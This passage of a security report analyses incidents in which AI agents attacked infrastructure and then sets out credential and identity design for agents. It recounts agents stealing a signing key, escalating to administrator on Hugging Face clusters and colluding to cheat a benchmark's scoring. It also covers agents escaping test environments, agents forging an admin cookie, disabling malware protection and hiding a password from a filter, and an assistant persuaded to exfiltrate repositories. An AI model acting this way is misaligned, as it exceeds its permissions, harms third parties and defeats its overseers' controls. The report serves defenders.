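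Another escalation began in Artifactory on 19 July, after the intrusion at Hugging Face had ended. Agents had earlier stolen the key the server uses to sign its tokens and left it, along with the means to decrypt it, in a part of the server that anyone could read without logging in. Agents running a different unreleased model found them and issued themselves a new administrator token. The escalation gave them administrator rights on a cluster in OpenAI's cloud, and on the same day agents read 956 secrets from the company's secrets store. Token expiry dates do not protect against a stolen signing key, because whoever holds the key can keep issuing valid tokens until the owner replaces it.

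### How many agents took part, and why

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack, whereas Hugging Face's accounts describe a single autonomous system. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI examining the board's more than 70,000 messages and files and some 1,300 transcripts of individual agents.

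OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but the board, which nobody at OpenAI had intended to create, made a credential found by one agent available to all the others. The agent that found the first working user tokens also discovered how to make a worker reveal its settings. Another agent repeated the method and posted it, and hundreds then abandoned other projects to work on Hugging Face. In an access graph, the board would be a store with edges to and from every agent.

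Many of the agents had been given tasks they could not solve. OpenAI's models have never produced a correct answer to 198 (22%) of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents with such tasks looked for a way to cheat. They soon worked out how to generate the secret strings that count as proof of success, but believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had not switched on that check, so the strings alone would have been enough.

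Wijk and colleagues, the METR investigators, conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. Hugging Face had inferred that the agents wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions, in a passage quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), and OpenAI's report also describes a search for solutions. The METR investigators had the advantage of being able to read the agents' reasoning, which Hugging Face could not. The reasoning shows that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected the shared research to be useful and were inclined to help their peers. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

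These figures are estimates. The investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, and their data was missing a small fraction of the activity. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them roughly $400,000 of free use of its models and could remove non-public information from their text. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note in the report.

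### Where the two companies' accounts differ

The two companies agree on the general path but not on every step. In the table, Hugging Face's side follows Delinea's interpretation of the timeline, and the times come from the two sources.

| Point | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Rights on the clusters | Administrator on two clusters within a second, and access to most others with the same configuration | "Administrator-equivalent, read-only" access to one cluster, and new containers in connected clusters |
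| Source of the connector credential | The object with 136 keys, read after taking over a node | A secret read with a worker's own service-account token |
| Entry to the private network | 11 July, 21:23 | 12 July, 22:59 |
| Use of forged identity tokens | Reading the agents' own private datasets | Downloading a 731 MB private file from a user's account |
| Automated build | Execution policies blocked the attempted compromise | Agents triggered a build to make it send a network signal |

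Hugging Face and OpenAI may disagree over cluster rights because Hugging Face knew which rights the connector credential carried, while OpenAI reconstructed what its agents had done with it. Both accounts would fit an agent that had full administrator rights but only listed a cluster's contents. Elsewhere in its report, OpenAI refers to administrative access "across multiple Hugging Face clusters", which is closer to Hugging Face's account. Defenders should assess the damage by the rights the agent held, because an intruder with the same credential could have changed or deleted what these agents only read.

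The right control depends on how the agent got the connector credential. If it had to take over a node first, blocking the metadata service might have stopped it. If the worker's own token was enough, as OpenAI reports, the agent could have skipped the node, and only a narrower role for the worker would have stopped it.

### What one case can establish

The agents' benchmark instructions were to find and exploit vulnerabilities, some tasks were unsolvable, and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, some with far larger reasoning budgets than its products allow. These unusual conditions make the intrusion weak evidence of how often an agent doing routine work, such as reconciling invoices, would look for other people's passwords. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when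 they ran with the software and standing instructions used in its products. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this. A hundredfold reduction would still leave about seven of the 700 attackers if it applied evenly, and a single agent had found both the tokens and the first way in.

Before the August reports appeared, the SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advised readers to treat OpenAI's description of its powerful model as marketing until others had corroborated it. Hugging Face's logs and the METR investigation have since confirmed much of the outline of OpenAI's account, although checking OpenAI's report was not part of METR's task. The SANS commentary also said that the techniques were mundane and only the autonomy was new, and that the strongest models solved only 10–20% of tasks on benchmarks like ExploitGym. That figure is less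 reassuring now, because OpenAI's August figures imply that its models had solved 700 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks at least once over many attempts.

The findings about Hugging Face's permissions depend much less on the model. A human intruder with the same tokens could have used the same connector credential, and the cluster would have accepted it. The agents, however, could try thousands of paths and immediately replace each one that failed. In a passage of the timeline quoted by Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, Hugging Face concludes that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders". For the same reason, we cannot conclude from this case that any single control would have stopped the agents. Each missing control would have blocked a particular request, but the agents had already made thousands of failed attempts and would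 probably have kept looking for another way in.

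## What other intrusions and tests show

The Hugging Face intrusion happened under unusual conditions, so it isn't enough on its own to show defenders how capable an intruder they should plan for. Other reports cover attackers running their own agents, agents overstepping a task, and outsiders misleading an organisation's agent. Many of these reports come from companies that sell security products or supplied the model involved, and few of their details have a second source.

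### A leaked secret and a key store

ARTEX is an open-source program for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The GitHub user Autumn-27 published it on 26 July 2026. The operator sets a goal, and agents plan and carry out the steps. Cybersecurity360's *Artex* describes how they divide the work. One agent breaks the goal into targets that can be checked. A planner reads a graph of the systems and weaknesses found so far and issues short tasks. Workers carry out the tasks and add their findings to the graph, which the planner then uses to choose the next tasks. An attacker doesn't need to know a network in advance, because ARTEX builds its own version of the access graph as it goes.

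Attackers began using ARTEX within weeks. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) reports that they had it search GitHub for application secrets, which programs use to log in. In the best-known case, an agent found a secret in public code and used it to sign in to Microsoft's identity service as the service principal the secret belonged to. It then requested data from Azure Key Vault, a store for keys and passwords. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* reports that a batch of requests failed because they used the wrong interface version. The agent had corrected them about 28 seconds later, and it was taking data from the vault five minutes after the search began.

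The service principal had permission to read the vault, and nobody had revoked its secret after it became public. The five-minute figure comes from Microsoft, which runs both services, and is counted from the start of the search, so the secret may have been exposed for far longer. Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) notes that this was one observed case, not an average. Accounts differ on the software. Help Net Security's article places the theft in an ARTEX campaign, while Cybersecurity360 writes that Microsoft attributed it to agentic software in general.

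GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets and wrote the Help Net Security article, tested the first step separately. Its researchers planted nine credentials in a simulated code repository, some of them only in older versions or side branches, and gave the repository to a copy of ARTEX that had no secret scanner. The agent found eight of the nine in every run in which it investigated the repository. It began looking within 6 to 13 seconds, even when the prompt asked only for a general security assessment. One of the keys it found had been in the current code for only one revision. The model refused to use the credentials, so the test supports only the discovery part of Microsoft's account.

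### ConnectWise's customers

In October 2026, Microsoft said that a group it calls Storm-0940 had attacked customers of ConnectWise, which sells IT management software. Microsoft considers the group aligned with the Chinese state. The group used ARTEX in two ways, with very different results. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* reports that the group first used ARTEX to try common passwords on 327 accounts in eight organisations. All of the more than 151,000 login attempts failed, and account lockouts stopped almost 98% of the activity.

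The group also held stolen credentials for several ConnectWise cloud applications, which customers had connected to their Microsoft 365 tenants (an organisation's own area in Microsoft's cloud). Signing in as an application requires no user, so lockouts and multi-factor authentication for employees didn't apply. The agents used four credentials to sign in more than 200 times in under four minutes. In one tenant, the security company Huntress saw an application add itself to the highest administrator role. The attackers also added new secrets, valid until 2028. A backup application should not be able to appoint administrators. Without that right, the attackers would have needed another way to escalate.

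The number of affected tenants is uncertain. Microsoft wrote that the group attempted to sign in to more than 2,250 tenants. According to the FBI's alert of 13 November, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*, the compromise gave access to that many. In its own data, Huntress found sign-in activity from the attackers' address in almost 1,000 tenants and successful sign-ins in more than 300. Its count is the better guide to actual access, although a successful sign-in does not show that the attackers took data. Huntress also noticed that the sign-ins went through the tenants in sorted order, a few seconds apart, which suggested a script working through a list, so this part of the attack would not have needed a language model.

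### How much the attackers' agents did alone

According to the FBI alert, attackers had used ARTEX since at least August against organisations in finance, government, health care, energy and other sectors. Some intrusions went "from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours". Microsoft had published the same figure on 21 October, so the FBI's figure may not be independent confirmation. Microsoft also said that most of Storm-0940's targeting had failed, according to The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack*.

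According to the alert, ARTEX has no model of its own, and the attackers' installations mostly used models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The FBI attributes this to the models' capabilities, low cost and lack of visible safeguards when a request is presented as penetration testing. Defenders therefore cannot count on a model provider to stop an attack, or assume that attackers need access to the best models.

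The security company CrowdStrike found that VAPOR PANDA, a group it links to China, used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) reports that a human operator steered the agents at key points. CrowdStrike confirmed activity after the initial break-in at nine of the organisations. The Vanguard USA puts the number of breached targets at about 140, so it matters whether a total counts attempts, breaches or confirmed activity inside a network.

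Amazon got its evidence from decoy servers it runs, some of which imitated language model providers. Between 3 October and 5 November, ARTEX agents sent these servers requests that contained records of their own campaigns. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* describes the largest campaign, in which agents took API keys from exposed AI applications, checked that they worked and used them to pay for further searches. In one campaign, the operators told the agents to grade every stolen credential by what it gave access to. The records named hundreds of targets, but Amazon warned that the attackers may not have breached all of them.

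### Storm-3168 and the deleted storage accounts

Microsoft's report on a group it calls Storm-3168 also describes agents misusing service principals in Azure. Microsoft links the group to an automated ransomware operation that the security company Sysdig named JADEPUFFER in July 2026. Nothing published so far connects Storm-3168 to ARTEX. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) gives six examples of groups that use the framework, and Storm-3168 is not among them. The list is not exhaustive, so a link remains possible, but for now it makes sense for defenders to treat the two as separate cases.

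Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities* reports that the attacker had credentials for two service principals. With the first, it carried out more than 300 successful discovery operations over about 15.5 hours. With the second, it made more than 150 attempts within 35 minutes to delete resources or collect credentials. During the worst seven minutes, it tried more than 100 times to delete storage accounts and deleted most of those it targeted. The second principal's assigned roles allowed these deletions.

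Some deletions failed because the victim had locked resources or switched on deletion protection, which worked even though the attacker had broad rights. Attempts to delete databases failed because the requests used an unsupported API version. Attackers' agents evidently do not correct every mistake, although the agent in the Key Vault case recovered from the same kind of error in half a minute.

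An employee of the victim had once posted one principal's credentials in a public GitHub discussion. The message was later edited, but Clubic's *Cette attaque pilotée par IA a ravagé un environnement Azure* reports that the secret was still readable in the edit history. Microsoft could not establish whether the attacker got it there. Microsoft inferred that agents ran the attack from the timing, the overlapping use of tokens and the division of tasks, but an ordinary script could leave some of the same traces.

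### Google's harvesting case and GTG-1002

Google investigated an attacker, probably motivated by money, who used an AI coding chatbot and a group of agents to plan, build and run a credential-harvesting campaign in less than six hours. According to Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*, the campaign compromised thousands of third-party credentials. The attacker had already broken into one organisation's cloud and ran the agents from there, so the agents' requests came from a legitimate company's addresses. The agents followed written playbooks for each part of the work, and they scanned for vulnerabilities, collected credentials and fixed technical problems without manual help. Google's incident-response company, Mandiant, saw the attacker deploy the system, so the account is first-hand but not independent of Google.

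Anthropic had described a similar division of work a year earlier. In November 2025, it reported that GTG-1002, a group it considered sponsored by the Chinese state, had jailbroken Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and used it for espionage. A human operator chose the targets and handed most of the intrusion to the agent, according to ChannelLife. The group tried to enter roughly 30 organisations and succeeded in a few cases, according to Security Today's *AI Used as Part of Sophisticated Espionage Campaign* (2025). These figures come from Anthropic, whose product the attackers used.

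The times quoted for such attacks cover different stages, so they do not show a trend. The table includes two more cases. Google's researchers saw attackers go from a compromised account to deep system access in 15 minutes, and *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* describes a slower attack at the security company Barracuda.

| Time | What it covers | Case |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | From the start of a search for secrets to the first data taken | Key Vault theft |
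| 15 minutes | From a compromised account to deep system access | One of Google's cases |
| Under 3 hours | From initial targeting to privileged access | Several Storm-0940 attacks |
| Under 6 hours | Planning, building and running a campaign | Google's harvesting case |
| 44 hours | From an unused cloud key to about ten compromised accounts | Barracuda |

The two shortest times matter most for planning a response, because they begin when the attacker already has a credential or is about to find one. Few organisations could investigate an alert and revoke a credential in five minutes if a person had to approve each step.

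### Agents that overstepped

In November 2026, WorkOS, which makes tools for software developers, confirmed that an agent had broken into one of its internal sales applications. A researcher had been running ARTEX on a security benchmark when the agent escaped its isolated environment. WorkOS acknowledged security failings and that it had been slow to detect the unauthorised requests. It has since disconnected its internally developed tools from the internet and replaced the credentials of connected services. The researcher confirmed deleting the customer data.

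In May 2026, Google's Gemini got into the systems of three companies during a test by Irregular, a firm that tests AI models. According to a column in SC Media, Gemini used working credentials from a public code repository in two cases and guessed a password in the third. The first two companies had not revoked the exposed credentials, and a limit on login attempts might have protected the third. Google confirmed the incidents in September and said that Gemini had stopped once it got in and that all three companies had been informed. Irregular got similar results with models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the column.

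Anthropic disclosed in July that three of its models had gained access to the systems of three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. One of the models, Mythos 5, also published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Revoking leaked credentials does not protect against a package that people install themselves.

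All of these agents were taking security tests, so their task included attacking something. Irregular also examined agents doing routine work in a simulated company called MegaCorp. TechRadar's *'No one asked them to'* describes three scenarios whose instructions did not mention hacking.

In the first scenario, agents had to retrieve information from the company wiki, which denied them access to one document. They searched the application's source code, found a secret key and used it to forge an administrator's session cookie. In the second, an agent had to download files to a backup server, but the server's malware protection blocked one file, which did contain malware. The agent found administrator credentials in a local script and used them to switch off the protection. In both scenarios, the agent had permission to read a file that held a powerful credential. If the credentials had been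 stored where the agents could not read them, the agents would not have bypassed the restrictions.

In the third scenario, which did not involve a stolen credential, two agents drafting social media posts were asked to include credentials from a technical document. When a filter that checked the wording for confidential data blocked the message, they hid the password in the text so that the filter would not recognise it. The agents should not have been able to read the credentials.

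Irregular observed this behaviour in several runs, but many of its prompts encouraged the agents to persist after errors. The results show that routine work can lead to privilege escalation, but not how often a company should expect it. Agents can also do damage within their normal permissions. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* includes a case from Mandiant in which an accounting agent got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive API calls in less than an hour, which a spending limit would have stopped.

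### Agents that outsiders misled

Mandiant also tests its clients' AI systems. In one assessment, its testers targeted an internal assistant that managed code repositories and the automated systems that build and release software. They convinced it that it was taking part in an authorised security test and gave it an access token for a GitHub repository they controlled. The assistant then copied sensitive internal repositories to the outside account.

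The company's network rules allowed the transfer because GitHub was an approved domain, and they did not check whose GitHub account would receive the data. The assistant could also use a credential supplied in conversation, which let the testers choose the destination. Limiting the assistant to the company's own GitHub accounts would have blocked the copy, however convincing the testers' story was. The testers deceived the assistant directly, but an indirect prompt injection, such as an instruction hidden in a file, could have exploited the same permissions. The only account of the test comes from Mandiant, which does not name the client.

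Real attackers have used similar methods. Biometric Update reports that an attacker found an exposed control page for an agent belonging to METR, whose staff helped investigate the Hugging Face intrusion. The attacker asked the agent for the API key it used to pay for its model, received it and used it for about three weeks. METR estimated that the model credits were worth about $600,000. Requiring a login would have kept the attacker out, and storing the key where the agent could not read it would have prevented the agent from revealing it. Mandiant also responded to software supply-chain attacks in which a group called TeamPCP used prompt injection against AI coding assistants and security scanners.

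### A simulated network without defenders

According to a post on Microsoft's community site, two models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network without human help, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) independently reached a similar finding. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete AISI's own simulated attack on a corporate network, which the institute estimates would take a person about 20 hours.

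The 32-step network had no defenders to notice unusual logins, revoke a stolen credential or disconnect a machine, so the result is closer to what an intruder could do over an unattended weekend than to an attack on a monitored network. Completing the simulation also doesn't show that a model is reliable, because a model that finishes only one run in ten still counts as having completed it. This difference in reliability matters less to an attacker who can start many runs cheaply than to a defender comparing models.

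The post also estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are about seven months behind closed ones at orchestrating attacks. If that gap holds, attackers could download models that match Mythos and GPT-5.5 at this by about February 2027, and no provider could cut off their access.

### The intruder to plan for

Most of these cases depended on a credential that the agent could read, that still worked and that had more permissions than the task required. OpenAI's agents also used credentials like this to move through Hugging Face's clusters. The role people played in the attacks varied much more.

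| Case | Credential or right used | Human direction |
|---|---|---|
| Key Vault theft | Application secret in public code | None needed to correct the failed requests |
| ConnectWise's customers | Stolen application credentials | Unclear |
| Storm-3168 | Credentials of two service principals | Unclear |
| Google's harvesting case | Access to a victim's cloud, obtained earlier | Prompt and playbooks at the start |
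| Gemini's test | Two published credentials and a guessed password | Testers set up the evaluation |
| Irregular's simulation | Keys and passwords in code and scripts | Ordinary work instructions |
| Mandiant's assessment | The assistant's own rights and the testers' token | Testers persuaded the assistant |

These reports may exaggerate the pattern, because Microsoft runs the service that checks the sign-ins and so is well placed to notice stolen credentials, and GitGuardian sells protection against them. But according to the post on Microsoft's community site, attackers in the AI-run intrusions that Microsoft had seen by July 2026 consistently got in through internet-facing services with known vulnerabilities. A defender who replaced every leaked secret but left such a service unpatched would still be exposed.

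Few of the attacks needed a previously unknown software flaw. Microsoft found that ARTEX introduces no new attack techniques. But in May 2026 Google disclosed what it called the first publicly confirmed case of a criminal using AI to develop an exploit for an unknown flaw. The flaw let attackers bypass two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool, and they had planned to use it on a large scale. A sensible minimum for most organisations is to plan for an intruder that can find a published secret within minutes, try it on many systems and correct its own failed requests. Those protecting especially valuable systems should also assume that the intruder may be able to exploit an unknown flaw in one of them.

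Attackers' agents are currently easy to notice. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that, by default, ARTEX does nothing to hide its rapid bursts of varied requests. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre wrote in November that such tools "trade stealth for speed", but warned that later ones may be designed to be quiet. Even a noisy attack can succeed if nobody is watching or if it ends before anyone responds. The account lockouts at Storm-0940's targets and the resource locks in the Storm-3168 case worked without anyone needing to notice the attack.

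## Giving an agent an identity and credentials

A team that deploys an agent has to decide whose identity the agent acts under, what its credential allows, how long the credential works and whether the agent can read it. Many of the intrusions described above succeeded because of one of these decisions, often made long before the attack.

### Whose identity the agent uses

The quickest way to get an agent working is to let it use an employee's login. An agent on a developer's laptop often does this by default because it runs under the developer's account. Two identity specialists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) object to this practice in the institute's *Back to the Future*. The agent gets all of the employee's access, and the logs record its actions as the employee's, so nobody can later prove who did what.

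With delegation, the employee keeps the login, and the agent receives a separate token that lets it act for the employee within limits. The agent can instead have its own service account, which has the same rights no matter who makes the request. Several programs can also share one service account, which then needs every right that any of them needs.

Let *U* be the employee's rights, *A* the rights the company has approved for the agent, and *A*₁ to *A*ₙ the rights that each program sharing an account needs. A misled agent can reach

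- *U* with the employee's login
- *U* ∩ *A* under delegation
- *A* with its own account
- *A*₁ ∪ … ∪ *A*ₙ with a shared account

Suppose a company has approved its finance agent to read six database tables. An employee may read 40 tables, including four of the agent's six but not the other two, one of which is the salary table. The agent could also share an account with two other programs, and the three together need 25 tables.

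| Identity | Tables a misled agent can read | Name in the database log |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's login | 40 | The employee |
| Delegation | 4 | The employee and the agent |
| Agent's own account | 6 | The agent |
| Shared account | 25 | The account |

Delegation also stops the finance agent from acting as a confused deputy. The salary table isn't in *U*, so a request for a colleague's pay returns nothing. An agent with its own account would need a separate check of the employee's rights. But delegation works fully only if the token issuer or the database applies both the employee's limits and the agent's. If they check only the employee's rights, the agent can again read 40 tables.

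An agent that reconciles invoices every night does not act for a particular employee, so it needs its own account. That account should have only the rights that would be safe to give to anyone who can influence the agent. An account shared by several programs is the hardest to defend because the organisation cannot cut off one program without cutting off the rest. OpenAI had this problem with a credential that its research workloads shared.

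NIST recommends giving every agent its own identifier, credentials and rights, and binding these to the user or system that operates it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) similarly says that logs should let investigators trace each meaningful action to the agent, the person or system that started it, the authorisation in force at the time and the environment in which it ran.

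### Exchanging a token for a narrower one

Many systems implement delegation with OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets one program act for a user without learning the user's password. An extension called token exchange lets a program exchange one token for another that suits the next service. In the invoice example, the employee logs in and the agent's software receives a token for that session. The software sends this token to the authorisation server, which issues tokens, along with the agent's own credential and the name of the database it needs to use. The server authenticates both parties, checks its policy and issues a new token.

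| Field in the new token | Content | Misuse it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The employee | Reading tables closed to the employee |
| Actor | The invoice agent | Passing the agent's actions off as the employee's |
| Audience | The invoice database | Using the token at the mail system |
| Scope | Read invoices | Changing or deleting invoices |
| Expiry | In 15 minutes | Using the token the next day |

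A token's audience is the service it is meant for. An attacker who takes over a tool's server receives every token that agents send to it, and could use those tokens to enter the mail or payroll system if they also worked there. A token with a single audience gives access only to the server the attacker already controls, provided that every other service checks the audience field and rejects the token.

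Anyone who has a copy of an ordinary token can still use it with the services in its audience. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), another OAuth extension, ties the token to a private key held by the client program, which uses the key to sign a short proof for every request. Someone who finds the token in a log cannot produce the proof, but an intruder who controls the client's machine may be able to use the key there.

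Scopes are often too coarse for an agent's task. A "read files" scope, for example, cannot limit an agent to reading one supplier's overdue invoices. NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, which let a program describe the access it needs in more detail. It also mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification meant to carry authorisation along a chain of people and agents so that the rights shrink with each delegation.

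An organisation can use these methods to issue a new credential for each task that expires when the task ends. Choosing the credential's scope is the difficult part, because it may not be clear at the start which tables the agent will need. If the model chooses the scope, a hostile document can cause it to request more access. Software outside the model should therefore derive the scope from the user's request or from a fixed list for each type of task.

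### Keeping the secret away from the agent

An agent can leak any credential it can read, however narrow its scope. A broker avoids this by holding the credential for the agent. The agent's software sends the broker a request without the credential. The broker checks that the agent may use the service, attaches the credential, forwards the request and removes the credential from the response if it appears there. An attacker can still plant a document instructing the agent to reveal its API key, but the key is in neither the agent's prompt nor its files.

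The broker also has to restrict where it sends each secret. Otherwise, a misled agent could get it to send the secret to an attacker's server. The broker should run under a separate account, preferably on a separate machine, so that an agent with a shell cannot read its files. In a comment to NIST, the company Project Navi proposed putting an untrusted agent, a hardened broker and a privileged runner in three separate containers, but there is no evidence yet of how well this design withstands attack. Microsoft documents a related pattern for agent authentication called a sidecar, a helper program that runs alongside the agent.

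A broker keeps the secret from the agent, but a misled agent can still make any request to the service that the credential allows, and the broker will attach the secret each time. Because the attacker has no copy to use elsewhere, stopping the agent or blocking it at the broker ends the misuse.

### A 90-day key and a 15-minute token

Suppose an attacker copies a credential at a random moment during its lifetime *L*. The time it has left is equally likely to be anything from zero to *L*, so the average is *L*/2. The chance that it still works at time *t* after the theft is

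*P*(*t*) = 1 − *t*/*L* for *t* ≤ *L*, and 0 after that

A 90-day key has 45 days left on average and a 15-minute token has 7.5 minutes, which is 8,640 times less.

| What the attacker has | Average time left | Works after 5 minutes | Works after 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90-day key | 45 days | 99.996% | 99.95% |
| 15-minute token | 7.5 minutes | 67% | 0% |
| 15-minute token and a 90-day means of renewal | 45 days | 99.996% | 99.95% |
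| Signing key | Until the owner replaces it | 100% | 100% |

A short token lifetime stops an attacker who finds the token in yesterday's log, but it protects less well against an agent that uses the token at once. In the Key Vault theft described earlier, the agent was taking data five minutes after it began searching. A 15-minute token obtained at a random point in its lifetime would still work five minutes later in two cases out of three.

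Fast revocation reduces the advantage of the short token. If the defender revoked every stolen credential exactly one day after the theft, the 90-day key would work for an average of 23 hours and 52 minutes, about 190 times as long as the token. But the token expires even if nobody notices the theft.

Short-lived tokens lose their advantage if an attacker can renew them. Many systems issue a refresh token alongside the short-lived one, which lets a program get a replacement without another login. An attacker who steals both can keep renewing until the refresh token expires or the owner revokes it. An attacker who stays on a machine where new tokens keep arriving can also maintain access. An organisation can make renewal harder to abuse by tying it to a key that cannot leave the machine, or by accepting each refresh token only once, so that a second use reveals the theft.

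A stolen signing key, such as the one OpenAI's agents took from Artifactory, is worse because its holder can create tokens with any name, scope and expiry date. Replacing the key helps only once every service has stopped trusting the old one. Hardware that signs tokens without releasing the key prevents the key from being copied, but an intruder with permission to request signatures can still get forged tokens while that permission lasts.

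### How organisations handle credentials now

Even a 90-day lifetime is optimistic for many keys in use. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub code changes during 2025, 34% more than the year before. The company sells protection against such leaks, so it benefits from alarming numbers. The total covers every string its detectors identified as a secret. About 45% of these strings did not match any specific service's format, and many may never have worked.

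GitGuardian has better evidence on how long leaked secrets last. It retested secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked in January 2026, compared with nearly 70% a year earlier. One of the report's headlines applies the figure to all "secrets leaked in 2022", which is too broad because the company retested only confirmed ones. GitGuardian says owners often leave a leaked key in place because build systems, container images and other teams' code contain copies of it, and revoking it could break all of them.

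Agents add new places for secrets to leak. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect agents to tools and data sources, and people often save the settings for each connection in a file. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in such files on public GitHub in 2025, of which 2,117 worked when it found them. Setup guides for popular MCP servers had shown users how to put keys directly into these files.

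An agent that runs under a developer's account may be able to read many other secrets. GitGuardian examined data that the malware Shai-Hulud 2 had collected from 6,943 machines, 59% of which were automated build machines. The data contained 33,185 different secrets, and at least 3,760 still worked. On average, each working secret was in about eight places on the same machine, so deleting one copy would have done little to protect it. GitGuardian wrote that about 30% of the machines held more than ten secrets, but the counts in the chart on its website add up to 44%.

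Organisations also need to know who is behind an agent's actions. For *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, surveyed 285 IT and security staff in September and October 2025. Only 28% said they could reliably trace an agent's actions to a person or system in all their environments. Another 46% said they could in some environments, 9% said they could not at all, and 16% were unsure. The survey also found that 44% used or planned to use static API keys for agents, but it did not separate current use from plans.

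Strata Identity, which sells software for managing agents' identities, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire, while the alliance's analysts interpreted the data (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). Respondents assessed themselves, so some of the 28% might be unable to trace a particular action if an investigator asked them to. The alliance's second survey found that 68% of organizations could not clearly tell agents' activity from people's (Cloud Security Alliance, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human*, 2026). That survey's sponsor, Aembit, also sells access management for software and agents.

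### One credential behind many agents

Companies now sell identity systems made for agents. Entra Agent ID, part of Microsoft's identity service, gives each agent its own account and keeps credentials off it. Datadog's *Entra Agent ID* (2026) shows how this design can concentrate the risk. Datadog sells security monitoring, including detection rules for Entra Agent ID.

In Microsoft Entra Agent ID, an organisation first creates a blueprint, a template for a kind of agent. It can create up to 250 agent identities from the blueprint in each tenant, and each identity can have a user account with a mailbox. Only the blueprint has credentials, so to act as an agent, the software uses them to get a first token and then exchanges that token for one in the agent's name.

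This design gives each agent its own rights and its own name in the logs. An intruder cannot take over an agent by adding a credential to its account. But anyone who can use the blueprint's credential can act as every agent made from it, in every tenant. If a blueprint had the maximum number of agents in each of three tenants, its credential would give access to 750 agent identities, and to another 750 user accounts if each agent had one. An ordinary application has one identity per tenant, so its credential would give access to three.

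Datadog staged an attack to show how this could work across two tenants. The attacker controlled an account that had the Agent ID Administrator role in a parent company's tenant, which allowed it to add credentials to blueprints. One blueprint had no agents in that tenant, but the company had used it to create an agent in a subsidiary's tenant. The agent helped employees who had lost access to their accounts, so it had permission to issue temporary passes that replace both the password and multi-factor authentication. By adding a credential to the blueprint, the attacker could act as the agent and issue a pass for the subsidiary's highest-level administrator.

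Microsoft does not allow agents to hold that administrator role, but the attacker could still reach it through the permission to issue passes. Without that permission, the agent would have been much less useful to the attacker. Tighter limits on who could change the blueprint would have stopped the attack earlier. The demonstration does not show that real attackers have used this route.

Microsoft advises using certificates or managed identities (whose credentials the cloud handles) in production, and keeping client secrets, which work like passwords, for development and testing. This makes existing credentials harder to steal, but it would not have stopped the attacker Datadog describes, who added a new one. Datadog therefore also recommends limiting which roles can add credentials and raising an alert whenever someone adds one.

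These measures help only the tenant that owns the blueprint. The subsidiary in the demonstration could not see or remove the blueprint's credentials, and could learn of a client secret from its sign-in logs only after someone had used it. Datadog recommends creating a local copy of an outside blueprint where possible, so that the organisation controls the credentials. Within one tenant, a company can separate low-risk and high-risk agents into different blueprints to limit what an attacker can reach with one stolen credential.

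### Official guidance and draft standards

NIST has not yet published requirements for agents' identities. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) propose a project to demonstrate how existing standards could apply to agents. The main standards they are considering have different roles.

| Standard | What it could do for an agent |
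|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 and 2.1 | Issue tokens that grant limited access |
| OpenID Connect | Confirm the identity of the user or agent |
| SPIFFE | Give a running program a cryptographic identity |
| SCIM | Create, update and remove its accounts across systems |
| NGAC | Express access rules as a graph of users, objects and attributes |
| MCP | Connect it to tools and data sources |

The concept paper by Booth and colleagues leaves open the harder questions of how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do, how to handle authority delegated by a user, and whether an agent's identity should last for one task or be permanent. It also leaves open how to decide who may see an answer that combines data from several sources. The first phase excludes RAG systems and outside agents from untrusted sources, so it will not cover a support agent that belongs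 to another company.

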